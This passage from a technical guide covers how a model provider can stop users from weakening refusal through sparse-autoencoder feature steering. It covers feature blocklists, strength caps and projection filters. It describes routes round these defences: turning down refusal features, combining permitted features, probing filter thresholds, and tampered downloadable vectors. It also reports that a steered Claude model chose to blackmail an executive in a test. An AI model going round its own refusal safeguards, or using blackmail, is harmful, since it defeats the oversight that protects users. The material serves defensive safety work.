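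A feature's label also depends on the prompts used to write it. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label features from the 20 prompts that activated each one most strongly, first in a mixed set of prompts and then within single categories. GPT-4 labelled one feature as requests with missing input when it used the mixed set. The label for the same feature changed to malware and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) requests with prompts about crime, and to requests to translate or transcribe attached media with prompts that exceeded the model's abilities. A provider that labels features only from ordinary conversations could miss the malware and doxxing label. It should also label them from harmful prompts, and look more closely at any feature that gets a harmful label from either set.

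### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does. They first passed each feature's direction through the model's final step, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature should promote most if it acts directly on the output.

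Their input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among those 20. A high score means that the feature is active on the same words it appears to promote. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and looked at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens:

P = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

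output score = P with steering − P without steering

If steering raises that token's probability from almost zero to 0.8, making it the top-ranked token, the output score is about 0.8. The rank has little effect on the score unless the token is very far down the list.

One feature in the study was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat the word "school", as though completing the phrase "primary school". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

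Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The two- to threefold improvement in the paper's abstract comes from comparing these results with lower scores that the benchmark's creators reported.

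A feature's label can be a poor guide to whether the feature belongs on a blocklist. A feature labelled "bomb-making" may only detect the subject and have little effect on what the model writes, so removing it would gain little. Another feature may strongly affect the output despite having a harmless-sounding label.

Keeping every feature with a low output score on the menu would be a mistake for refusal. The score measures whether a feature promotes particular words, but a feature can also affect the output through later layers. Between halfway and two-thirds of the way through both Gemma models, features tended to score low on both measures. Ember's features came from about 60% of the way through its two Llama models. If Llama resembles Gemma in this respect, a low output score there would be weak evidence that a feature is safe.

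### Selecting by the prompts that activate a feature

Instead of reading labels, the provider can count how often each feature is active on prompts that the model refuses. Joad and colleagues used a firing-rate separation score, adapted from earlier work on hallucination:

score = (share of refused harmful prompts on which the feature is active) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which it is active)

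The researchers left out harmful prompts the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused, so that its mistakes would not distort the comparison. They also checked feature activity only at the token immediately before the reply.

Suppose a provider tests three features on 100 prompts of each type:

| Feature | Active on refused harmful prompts | Active on answered harmless prompts | Score |
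|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 0.85 |
| B | 95 | 92 | 0.03 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0.08 |

Feature A is an obvious candidate for the blocklist. Feature B scores only 0.03, but the score ignores how strongly a feature is active. B would get the same score even if it were ten times stronger on the harmful prompts. Comparing average activity as well as firing rates would reveal such a difference. Feature C may control refusals of one kind of request, such as fraud, that is rare in the test set. Calculating the score separately for each kind of harm would show this.

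There is good evidence that the score finds features connected with refusal. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features for each of their 11 refusal categories and steered Gemma with each average. At the highest strength tested, Gemma refused between 71% and 100% of harmful prompts, up from 50%. Directions built from random features had much weaker and less regular effects. However, like the team's other steering tests, these only increased refusal.

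The success of this method seems to conflict with the view of Arad and colleagues that a feature's activity on the input does little to predict its effect in steering. The difference may come from where each group measured activity. Joad and colleagues measured it at the last token before the reply, where the model is about to refuse or comply, whereas Arad and colleagues measured it on passages from general text.

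The score can't separate recognising harm from refusing, because the two groups of prompts differ in both. Yeo and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B represent harm and refusal with different features. A small set of features mattered for refusal across seven kinds of harm, while others were specific to one kind and seemed to represent the harmful subject itself. Suppressing the subject-specific features reduced activity in the shared refusal features by about half in both models. Suppressing a much larger random set of features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

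A user could weaken refusal by turning down a feature that only helps the model detect danger. Suppressing subject-specific features alone had little effect on Llama's replies but more on Gemma's. A cautious provider would block negative steering on both the danger-detecting features and the refusal features.

The provider must decide how many features to block. Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each category in a dictionary of 16,384. The lists overlapped so heavily that together they contained only about 1,200 features, a little over 7% of the dictionary. Blocking all of them would still leave about 15,000 features available. But Joad and colleagues chose the cut-off of 1,000 to study overlap, and many features near the bottom of each list may have little to do with refusal.

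Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give another reason to distrust rankings of this kind. They tested four statistical scores on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, in tasks such as making text more positive or less toxic, but did not test refusal. When they replaced half of the 100 top-ranked features with random picks from the next 100 or so, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original, so a feature just below the cut-off can matter as much as one above it.

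### Selecting by direction

The provider already has a set of perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … that span the blocked subspace. It can compare every feature with that subspace without running any more prompts. If d is a feature's direction, rescaled to length 1, its overlap is

s = √((u₁ · d)² + (u₂ · d)² + …)

With a single blocked direction, s is the size of the cosine, ignoring its sign.

The threshold should depend on how many directions the provider blocks. A random direction in d dimensions typically has an overlap of about √(k/d) with a k-dimensional subspace. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.035 for a blocked subspace of five dimensions and 0.16 for one of a hundred. An overlap of 0.2 would therefore be far above the typical random value with five blocked dimensions, but only slightly above it with a hundred.

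This rule catches features with misleading labels and features that were rarely active on the provider's test prompts. But it depends entirely on the blocked subspace, so it will miss a feature aligned with a refusal direction the provider never found.

Yeo and colleagues compared ways of finding the features that control refusal. Choosing those with the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction worked on Llama but failed on Gemma. They suspected that this favoured features from the layer where they had calculated the direction and missed important ones in other layers. Taking candidates from every layer and ranking them by their estimated effect on the output worked on both models. A provider that offers steering at several layers should compare each feature with refusal directions from that feature's layer, and not take a low cosine similarity as proof that a feature is harmless.

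Feature selection is likely to miss subject-specific harm features, because they can affect refusal through later layers. Limiting each feature's overlap with a blocked direction also doesn't prevent several permitted features from adding up to that direction.

### Selecting by measured effect

The most direct rule is to steer with each feature and see whether the model answers more harmful requests. It needs no assumptions about labels, activity or geometry, but it is expensive. Testing 24,576 features in both directions, at three strengths, on 100 harmful prompts would take

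24,576 × 2 × 3 × 100 ≈ 14.7 million replies.

A shortlist of 500 features would need 300,000, which is much more manageable.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used such a shortlist to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more often. They recorded which features were active on at least two tokens of a single refusal. Fewer than 100 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary qualified. They then amplified these candidates on a random sample of 250 prompts and chose the feature that most strongly and consistently increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

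A provider can work in the same way, but it should draw its shortlist from many refusals and steer each feature down as well as up. It also needs to judge complete replies. Yeo and colleagues tested a faster method that estimates each feature's effect on the first word of the reply, but it did badly on its own because refusal takes more than one word.

Testing features one at a time can also give false reassurance. Goodfire noticed that a single feature was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but that preventing one often required turning down several features together. It suggested that later layers may restore what a single change removes. Joad and colleagues cite a related finding that some refusal features stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. Turning down a refusal feature may therefore have little effect when the provider tests it alone, but a large effect when a user turns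 it down with others. The provider should test groups of related features as well as single ones.

Steering damages models in general. Tests on randomly chosen features have found that steering with most of them makes the model comply with at least one request it would otherwise refuse, so removing every feature with any such effect would eliminate much of the dictionary. The provider needs a threshold, such as removing a feature only if it increases harmful compliance clearly more than random directions of the same strength do.

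A sensible approach is to start with a broad shortlist and narrow it by testing. The shortlist includes any feature with a suspicious label, a high separation score or a high overlap. The provider steers with each shortlisted feature, alone and in groups. It should also test a random sample of the remaining features. If many of those raise harmful compliance, the shortlist is too narrow.

### Duplicate and split features

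Removing a feature achieves little if a near-copy stays on the menu. Goodfire often found what it called echo features, which seemed to be active on similar inputs. The way it trained its autoencoders offers an explanation. Training penalised the sum of all the features' activity, so one feature at strength 1 and two identical features at strength ½ cost the same:

1 = ½ + ½

That penalty does not favour merging the copies. Goodfire noted that a different penalty would. If training penalised the square roots of the strengths instead, two copies at half strength would incur a penalty of √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41, compared with 1 for a single feature at full strength.

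Echo features are a greater problem for harmful content than for refusal. One surviving copy of a violent-content feature may be enough to produce violent content, since turning up a single feature usually works. A user will often need to turn down several features to reduce refusal, so removing most of the copies could help even if the provider misses one.

Feature splitting is a looser kind of duplication, in which the autoencoder divides one broad concept into several narrower features with related meanings and similar directions. Refusal, for example, might split into features for declining to give medical advice, declining to help with crimes, and apologising. Liu and colleagues found that a split feature could rank low on a statistical score and still lie close to the direction that separated the two behaviours being compared.

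They used this to improve steering by adding the nearest neighbours of high-ranking features to the set. Performance rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method, though by at most 4.5 percentage points and sometimes by almost nothing. A provider can use the same method to find more features to remove, by looking up the features with the highest cosines to each one on the blocklist and testing them too. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.9 supplies 90% as much of the removed direction at the same steering strength, so it should rarely remain available to users. Near-copies may also be active on the same prompts but differ in direction, so the provider should compare activity as well.

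O'Brien and colleagues noted that larger dictionaries typically contain finer-grained features. A larger dictionary can also contain features with no close match in a smaller one for the same model, so the provider can't transfer a blocklist between dictionaries by matching each entry with its nearest counterpart. It has to repeat the selection whenever it retrains the autoencoder, even if the language model has not changed.

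The autoencoder's training text also affects which features end up in the dictionary. Goodfire found that autoencoders trained on ordinary web text worked less well for chat, perhaps because many influential features appear only on the special tokens of a chat. It also traced its harmful features to conversations in its training data. A provider could filter out those conversations before training the autoencoder and have fewer harmful features to remove. This would make the features offered to users safer, but it wouldn't change what the language model can do, because the model would still contain the same directions.

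### What too long a blocklist costs

Removing a feature from the dictionary doesn't change the model, so it refuses as it did before. But customers and researchers who had a good reason to use the feature lose access to it.

For customers who want a more cautious model, losing the refusal features may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues compared steering with a short system prompt that told Phi-3 Mini to consider safety before replying. WildGuard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, MMLU a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K a set of school mathematics problems:

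| Method | Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Refusal feature, moderate | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature, strong | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts, but also lowered its scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Refusals did not explain the lower scores, as the team found no cases of the steered model declining to answer a test question. The system prompt cut the success rate of jailbreaks spread over several turns from 56% to 29%, slightly better than the strongest steering, which cut it to 33%.

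O'Brien and colleagues suggest in their abstract that refusal features may be closely tied to a model's general abilities, but their control experiment weakens that reading. When they amplified a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy, test scores fell by as much or more. The damage therefore seems to come from strong feature steering in general. They recommend steering only when necessary, as Goodfire's jailbreak defence did. A customer who wants that kind of defence needs the refusal feature.

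A long blocklist also removes features with innocent uses. For example, Joad and colleagues found a feature for both malware requests and missing attachments. A company might want to turn that feature up so that its assistant notices missing files, but a blocklist aimed at crime would remove it.

Some customers want to read features without changing them, and if the provider deletes refusal features completely, these customers lose a useful signal for detecting jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues trained one classifier on the activity of refusal features and another on the full activations, using only plainly worded prompts, then tested both on a mixture of plain and disguised prompts. The classifier that used refusal features was right 86% of the time on Gemma and 75% on Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for the other classifier.

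Researchers who study refusal would lose most, because a blocklist removes the features they need. They already depend on whatever dictionaries are available. Joad and colleagues, for example, left Qwen out of their feature analysis because they found no public autoencoder for the version they were using. If the provider does not say what is missing, a filtered dictionary could be worse than none, because a researcher might find few refusal features in it and conclude that the model represents refusal in some other way.

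### Graded access

Safety researchers could email Goodfire to request the removed features, and the company said it evaluated these requests carefully. It did not publish its criteria or say how many requests it granted.

A provider could also grade access by what a user may do with each feature:

| Access | Suitable features | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Steer in both directions | Features with no measured effect on refusal | All customers |
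| Steer upwards only | Refusal features | All customers |
| Read activity only | Features that recognise harmful subjects | Customers building safety monitors |
| Full access | Everything on the blocklist | Approved researchers |

Even if users can only turn features up, the provider needs to check each feature's direction as well as the sign of the coefficient. Turning up another available feature that points opposite to the refusal feature has the same effect as turning refusal down. The overlap calculation finds such features because it ignores sign.

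Letting users read feature activations is safer than letting them steer the model, but it still carries risk. A persistent user could watch the refusal features while rewording a prompt and learn which wordings make those features less active. To reduce this risk, the provider could show only whether a feature exceeded a threshold, or show exact values only to approved customers.

Researchers need approved access to the blocked features most when the model's weights are secret, because they can't train their own autoencoder. The provider would then be deciding who may study its own safety training, which would be easier to accept if it published its criteria and allowed appeals. If the weights are open, researchers with the hardware can train an autoencoder themselves, so being denied access is an inconvenience. Approved accounts also need protection, since an attacker who stole one would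 get everything the blocklist was meant to withhold.

### When the dictionary is public

A blocklist hides little if anyone can download the complete autoencoder, because users can look up the removed directions and find the permitted features that resemble them.

Goodfire released its autoencoders in January 2025 and described them in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* as the ones that powered Ember. It wrote on the download page for the 70B version that "toxic features were removed" before release, and it said the same of the 8B version. The public files therefore did not include these features, though researchers could request them. Goodfire did not define "toxic" or mention refusal features.

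Leaving out the labels offered less protection. Goodfire directed users on its download pages to its own software for the labels, but Neuronpedia later published automatically generated labels for the released 70B features. A provider should expect outsiders to label any features it publishes.

Even careful filtering can't keep the removed directions secret when the language model is open. Anyone with enough computing power can train a new autoencoder on the same model, and Goodfire named the public chat dataset it used. The new dictionary would probably contain similar directions, though its features would not match the old ones one for one.

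A blocklist on a hosted service can still be useful after its contents become known. If users can steer only with the features the provider offers, knowing a removed direction does not by itself let them apply it. The provider should therefore judge the blocklist by what users can still do with the remaining features.

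## Limiting how strongly a user can steer

Besides blocking certain features, a provider can cap how strongly a user steers. A cap takes little computation because the software only has to measure the steering vector's length, and it also limits steering along directions that the provider never identified. Choosing the cap is difficult because the strength customers need for steering to work may already be enough to weaken refusal.

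### What a cap can limit

The simplest cap applies to each feature's coefficient. Even when every feature's vector has a fixed length, this controls the total only if the user picks one feature at a time. Two perpendicular features that add vectors of length 3 and 4 together add a vector of length 5. If they point the same way, the total is 7. The provider should therefore cap the total as well:

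‖α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …‖ ≤ L

If the combined steering vector is too long, the software can reject the request or shrink the vector without changing its direction. Limiting the number of features is cruder, because one strong feature can add more to the vector than ten weak ones. The right limit depends on how the permitted features add up.

The strength of steering also depends on how many layers the user steers. A user who adds the same vector at ten layers has added ten times its length by the last one, although the layers in between may counteract some of it. The provider can cap the total across layers or allow steering at only one layer, as Goodfire did in its 2024 preview. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) gives indirect evidence that the number of layers has its own effect on strength. Its method multiplies part of the model's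 attention calculation instead of adding a vector. Raising the multiplier changed the activations almost at once and then had little further effect, while steering more layers increased the change smoothly.

A provider can also choose which tokens users may steer. In its 2024 study, Anthropic steered the whole prompt, including the user's question, and suggested that steering only the reply might give cleaner results. Steering only the reply would also keep the user's vector away from the end of the prompt, where Yeo and colleagues found refusal features most active. It is uncertain how much this would protect refusal, because the vector would still affect every later word.

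Another approach limits where the activation ends up instead of how much the user adds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses an operation called a floor. Applied to a refusal direction r̂, it would be

x → x + max(0, τ − r̂ · x) r̂

The floor raises the activation's component along r̂ to the threshold τ only when it is below τ. This suits refusal poorly because harmless prompts should have a low component. A floor high enough to protect refusals of harmful prompts would make the model refuse harmless ones too, and a floor at the harmless level would let a user lower a harmful prompt's component to that level. A low floor could still prevent extreme reductions.

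### Goodfire's rule and relative caps

For its preview on Llama 3 8B, Goodfire scaled every intervention to lie between plus and minus the largest activation it had seen for that feature in its labelling data:

−h_max ≤ α ≤ h_max

Each feature therefore had its own limit, based on activations the model had produced without steering. A feature's activation is never below zero, so the negative half of the range was not based on observed values. Goodfire allowed negative values so that users could block a feature.

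For refusal features, the negative half of the range is the dangerous one, because the rule would let a user push a feature as far below zero as it had ever risen above it. The change can be larger if the software sets the feature to the chosen value instead of adding to it. For example, if a prompt already activates the feature at h_max, setting it to −h_max changes it by 2h_max. The limit also depends on a single extreme value, so one unusual passage in the labelling data could raise it.

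The main alternative is to measure the added vector against the model's ordinary activations. If R is the average length of unsteered activations at a layer, the relative strength is

‖αv‖ / R

and the provider caps this ratio. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used the same ratio to compare steering across layers and models.

The two rules can give quite different limits. Suppose the average activation has length 20, and two features, each with a direction of length 1, have highest recorded activations of 4 and 12. Under Goodfire's rule, a user could add a length of up to 4 with the first feature (20% of the average) and 12 with the second (60%). A relative cap of one half would allow a length of 10 with each, which is two and a half times the first feature's highest recorded activation but less than the second sometimes reaches naturally.

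A menu service can apply both rules and enforce whichever is stricter. A service that accepts any vector has no labelling data for the vectors users upload, so it needs the relative cap.

### The push along a refusal direction

Neither rule takes account of direction. What matters for refusal is the added vector's component along r̂, which this section calls the push. By the definition of the dot product,

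push = αv · r̂ = ‖αv‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the added vector and r̂. The push is the length of the added vector times its cosine with the refusal direction. If the provider caps the length at L and rejects any vector whose cosine is larger than c in size, then

|push| ≤ L × c

A cosine threshold alone doesn't limit the push along r̂, because the user can make the vector as long as they like. If the only filter is a cap L on the vector's length, the push can still reach L when the user points the whole vector along r̂.

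Take a length cap of half the average activation length and a cosine threshold of 0.10. The largest possible push is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5% of the average length. Other combinations give these bounds:

| Length cap (share of average length) | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
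| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 100% |

If the provider blocks several directions, it replaces the cosine with the steering vector's overlap with the subspace they span, and the same bound then covers every direction in that subspace. The bound applies to each layer separately, so a user who can steer ten layers could push by 5% at each.

### Comparing the push with the gap

Whether 5% is small depends on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are. The gap between their averages is ‖r‖, the length of the difference-in-means vector. The largest share of the gap that a user can cross is

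L × c / ‖r‖

With an average activation length of 20, the limits above allow a push of 10 × 0.10 = 1. That is an eighth of the way from the average harmful prompt to the average harmless one if the gap between them is 8, and half the way if the gap is 2. The provider should measure the gap at the layer and token positions where users can steer.

Some harmful prompts lie much closer to the harmless ones than the average harmful prompt does, so a small push may be enough to move them into the harmless range. A better check than comparing averages is to subtract the largest permitted push from each harmful prompt's component along r̂ and count how many then fall within that range.

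Steering can have a large effect even at a strength of 5% of the average activation length. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions for emotions. In one test, the model acted as an email assistant and had the opportunity to blackmail an executive. It did so in 72% of trials when steered towards "desperate" at 5% strength, and in none when steered in the opposite direction at the same strength. These are not refusal directions, and in at least one of their other experiments the team steered several layers at once, so the total strength may have been more than 5%, but a provider still can't assume that 5% is harmless.

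The bound also limits only the push along r̂, which may not closely predict the effect on behaviour. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along directions for seven behaviours, including refusal, at a relative strength of 0.20, and measured how steering one behaviour changed the others. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two directions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. When signs were ignored, the correlation was 0.04. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that a vector will not affect refusal, and the provider still has to test the limits by measuring harmful compliance.

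### What a tighter cap costs customers

Anthropic's 2024 study is the best-known attempt to find a usable range of steering strengths. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at nine strengths from −20 to 20 on the study's own scale. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little for any feature. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

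Inside this "sweet spot", steering still changed the model's answers a lot. One feature raised the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Another, labelled as awareness of gender bias, raised a measure of age bias by 13%. Capping steering strength at the point where the model's ability starts to fall will keep the model useful, but it may leave refusal as easy to change as these answers.

Theory suggests why. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that the loss in prediction quality grows with the square of the steering coefficient when the coefficient is small:

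loss ≈ kα²

Here k is a constant that depends on the model and the steering vector. The same shape appeared in real language models. Halving the strength cuts the loss to about a quarter, while the effect on behaviour may shrink by less. A user can therefore steer gently with very little loss in the quality of the replies.

More recent measurements show that ordinary steering can already be costly. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, the tool that chose features and strengths from a description of the wanted behaviour. They used 14 descriptions, such as "humorous" or "concise", on 171 MMLU questions:

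| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with Auto Steer | Coherence without steering (out of 5) | Coherence with Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 46.3% | 4.57 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 73.4% | 4.95 | 3.89 |

The team counted a reply with no properly marked answer as wrong, so part of the fall may come from broken formatting rather than lost knowledge. They tested only the strengths that the tool chose, so the results can't show where a better cap would lie. The results suggest, though, that some customers would have been better off with weaker steering.

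Raj looked for the strongest setting that stayed within a fixed loss of accuracy on three benchmarks. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering, there were 56 cases. Raj then checked each chosen setting on new questions:

| Permitted loss (percentage points) | Cases with a usable setting | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 |
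| 3 | 55 | 40 |
| 5 | 56 | 43 |

Raising the permitted loss from one point to three allowed far more steering, but raising it to five added little. Raj notes that the low figures at the one-point limit may partly reflect statistical uncertainty. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because at the three-point limit, accuracy fell by an average of ten points on school mathematics problems, which Raj had not used to choose the settings.

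The same settings give a rough idea of how much refusal changes within a range customers would accept. When Raj steered the models against refusal and had them write full replies to 24 prompts, the average refusal score fell from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop is modest, but Raj chose the strengths using multiple-choice questions, whereas a user looking for a bypass would tune them on written replies.

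### Why one cap doesn't fit every case

A single limit on steering strength for the whole service will be too loose for some layers and models and too tight for others. Activation lengths vary with depth and between model families, so, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) explains, a fixed coefficient can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 20 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by only about 6 degrees.

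The angle probably matters most. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only the direction of an activation did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. This supports a relative cap over a fixed one.

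The provider should choose carefully which activation length to base a relative cap on. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths varied much more from prompt to prompt in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, and that the first token of a prompt was an outlier in Llama and Qwen. The provider should leave that token out of the average. For a model like Gemma, the provider can scale the cap to the length of each token's activation, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* does with its steering vectors.

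Features also differ in how they respond to steering. Goodfire could steer reliably with some features, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It suspected that the model spreads some features over several layers, so an edit at one layer changes only part of them. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) chose the best strength separately for each concept. If a provider raises the cap until the least responsive features work, users get far more strength than they need with the others.

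One solution is to derive each feature's cap from the push it would cause. If the provider permits a push of P, and a feature with a direction of length 1 has an overlap s with the blocked subspace, the limit is

|α| ≤ P / s

With P = 1, a feature with an overlap of 0.25 gets a limit of 4. A feature with an overlap of 0.05 gets a limit of 20, so the general length cap of 10 would apply first. Features unrelated to refusal keep their full range, and the provider doesn't have to remove the related ones entirely.

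Limits that work for one direction or language may also fail for another. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) sets floors along a direction associated with a model's usual assistant character, at percentiles of the values measured in ordinary use. For a closely related direction in Qwen 3 32B, a different percentile and slightly earlier layers worked well. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors calibrated on English did not transfer to other languages. Similarly, a provider that measures the gap between harmful and harmless prompts only in English could set refusal limits that fail in other languages.

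### When incoherence makes a cap look safe

Very strong steering can produce fewer harmful answers than moderate steering, because the model's output stops making sense. Each later layer rescales the residual stream before processing it. If the added vector is a hundred times as long as the original activation, the prompt accounts for only about 1% of the layer's input. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as the strength grows, the model's output comes to depend only on the steering vector.

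A model in that state answers a harmful request with repeated words or fragments, so the rate of harmful compliance may rise with steering strength and then fall. Sofroniew and colleagues saw a similar pattern when steering along the direction for anger. Blackmail was most common at a strength of about 0.025 and became rarer at higher strengths, apparently because the anger steering disrupted the model's planning. At 0.1, the model revealed the executive's secret to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

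Suppose a provider tests its service only at the maximum steering strength it allows and finds a harmful compliance rate of 2%, because nearly all the replies are gibberish. At half that strength the rate might be 30%, and a user can choose that setting. The provider therefore has to test a range of strengths up to the maximum and rely on the highest rate it finds.

The provider also has to decide how to count incoherent replies. Raj found that some steered replies never ended, even with a higher length limit, and excluded 12 of 288 sets of replies for this reason. Seven of the 12 involved steering Llama 3.1 8B against refusal. Many such exclusions can change the result considerably. If 60 of 100 replies are gibberish, 20 are refusals and 20 are harmful answers, the harmful compliance rate is 20% of all replies but 50% of the coherent ones. The provider should report both figures, since a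 slightly weaker setting could turn many of the incoherent replies into harmful answers.

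## Checking a submitted vector against the refusal directions

A cap on steering strength is the same in every direction, so a user can use the full permitted strength to weaken refusal. A projection filter also checks the vector's direction. If the vector points along a known refusal direction, the filter either rejects it or removes its component along that direction before the model runs.

### Two forms of the filter

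If r̂ is the refusal direction, rescaled to length 1, then −r̂ is the direction that suppresses refusal. The rejecting filter calculates the cosine between the user's vector and −r̂ and compares it with a threshold τ:

reject if −(αv · r̂) / ‖αv‖ > τ

The formula uses αv instead of v because a negative coefficient reverses the direction.

The cleaning filter accepts the vector but first subtracts its component along r̂:

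v → v − (r̂ · v) r̂

Suppose r̂ = (1, 0), the threshold is 0.10 and a user wants to add (−1, 7). The vector has a length of about 7.07 and a cosine of 0.14 with −r̂, so the rejecting filter blocks it. Cleaning it instead leaves (0, 7), which is 99% of the original length. A customer whose vector slightly exceeds the threshold by accident therefore loses much less from cleaning than from rejection. Rejection also needs a length cap, whereas cleaning removes the whole component along r̂ whatever the vector's length.

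For a blocked subspace with perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, …, the rejecting filter uses the overlap with the whole subspace:

reject if √((u₁ · v)² + (u₂ · v)² + …) / ‖v‖ > τ

The cleaning filter subtracts the vector's component along each of the unit vectors.

Checking a vector against each refusal direction separately would be weaker than checking its overlap with the subspace they span. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.10 to each of five perpendicular directions would pass five separate checks at that threshold, but its overlap with the subspace is √5 × 0.10, or about 0.22.

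Cleaning shortens the vector, which also weakens the effect the customer wanted. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, correct for this by stretching the cleaned vector back to its original length. If s is the overlap, the stretch multiplies what remains by

1 / √(1 − s²)

After removing the refusal component from a submitted vector, a provider can stretch the remainder back to the vector's original length. This lengthens the remainder by only 0.5% at an overlap of 0.10 and by 25% at 0.60, but at 0.99 it makes the remainder seven times as long. A user who submits a vector that is almost entirely a refusal direction would then get a strong push along whatever was left, which could include a refusal direction the provider never found. It is safer to leave cleaned vectors short, or to stretch them only when the overlap was small.

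### One-sided and two-sided checks

The first formula above is one-sided, because it blocks only vectors that push against refusal. A two-sided check ignores the sign and rejects a vector if

|v · r̂| / ‖v‖ > τ

The one-sided check lets customers make a model more cautious, which is a legitimate use. However, it relies on pushing towards refusal always being safe, and the evidence for that varies between models. Li and Kasneci steered three models in both directions along vectors for ordinary behaviours and measured harmful compliance under jailbreak prompts. On two Qwen models, compliance mostly rose with positive coefficients and fell with negative ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it often rose with both. Under one automated jailbreak method, the average increase was 14.3 percentage points at a coefficient of 1 and 12.7 points at −1. When two opposite vectors both weaken safety, a one-sided check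 will accept at least one of them, because at most one can point against r̂.

The sign is also harder to interpret in a subspace. The Gram–Schmidt procedure subtracts earlier directions from later ones, and adding what remains may not increase refusal. A provider that wants a one-sided check should therefore compare the vector with each original refusal direction instead of the basis vectors. If the original directions are perpendicular, as in the cones Wollschläger and colleagues found, the provider can combine the components that push against refusal and ignore the rest.

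A two-sided check is the better default for uploaded vectors. The provider can still let users make the model more cautious by offering its own control that adds a refusal vector the provider has tested.

### What each form tells the user

When the provider rejects a vector, the customer knows that the vector caused the request to fail and can try another. But each response also shows which side of the threshold a vector falls on, so a persistent user can gradually learn the threshold and, with enough requests, roughly which direction the filter blocks. The provider can slow this down by limiting rejected requests per account and by not returning a score with the rejection. Keeping the threshold and direction secret matters less when the model's weights are open.

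Silent cleaning gives a probing user less information, but it can invalidate a researcher's experiment. Suppose a researcher uploads a vector to test whether it affects refusal. The service removes the component along r̂, the model refuses as usual, and the researcher concludes that the vector has no effect. Testing at increasing strengths would be just as misleading, because the service would alter the vector each time.

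The provider can avoid this by stating in its documentation that it cleans vectors and by marking each reply that used a cleaned one. It should not return the cleaned vector, because the user could subtract it from the original to get the removed component, which is a multiple of r̂ when the filter blocks a single direction.

A service could also clean vectors that overlap slightly with the refusal directions and reject those that overlap heavily, because cleaning those would remove most of what the user asked for.

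### The test on tampered vectors

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of both forms. It examines the risk to people who download other people's steering vectors, as some already do from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers altered a small share of the words in the example texts used to calculate a vector, so that the vector kept its advertised effect but also pointed partly in a direction that suppresses refusal.

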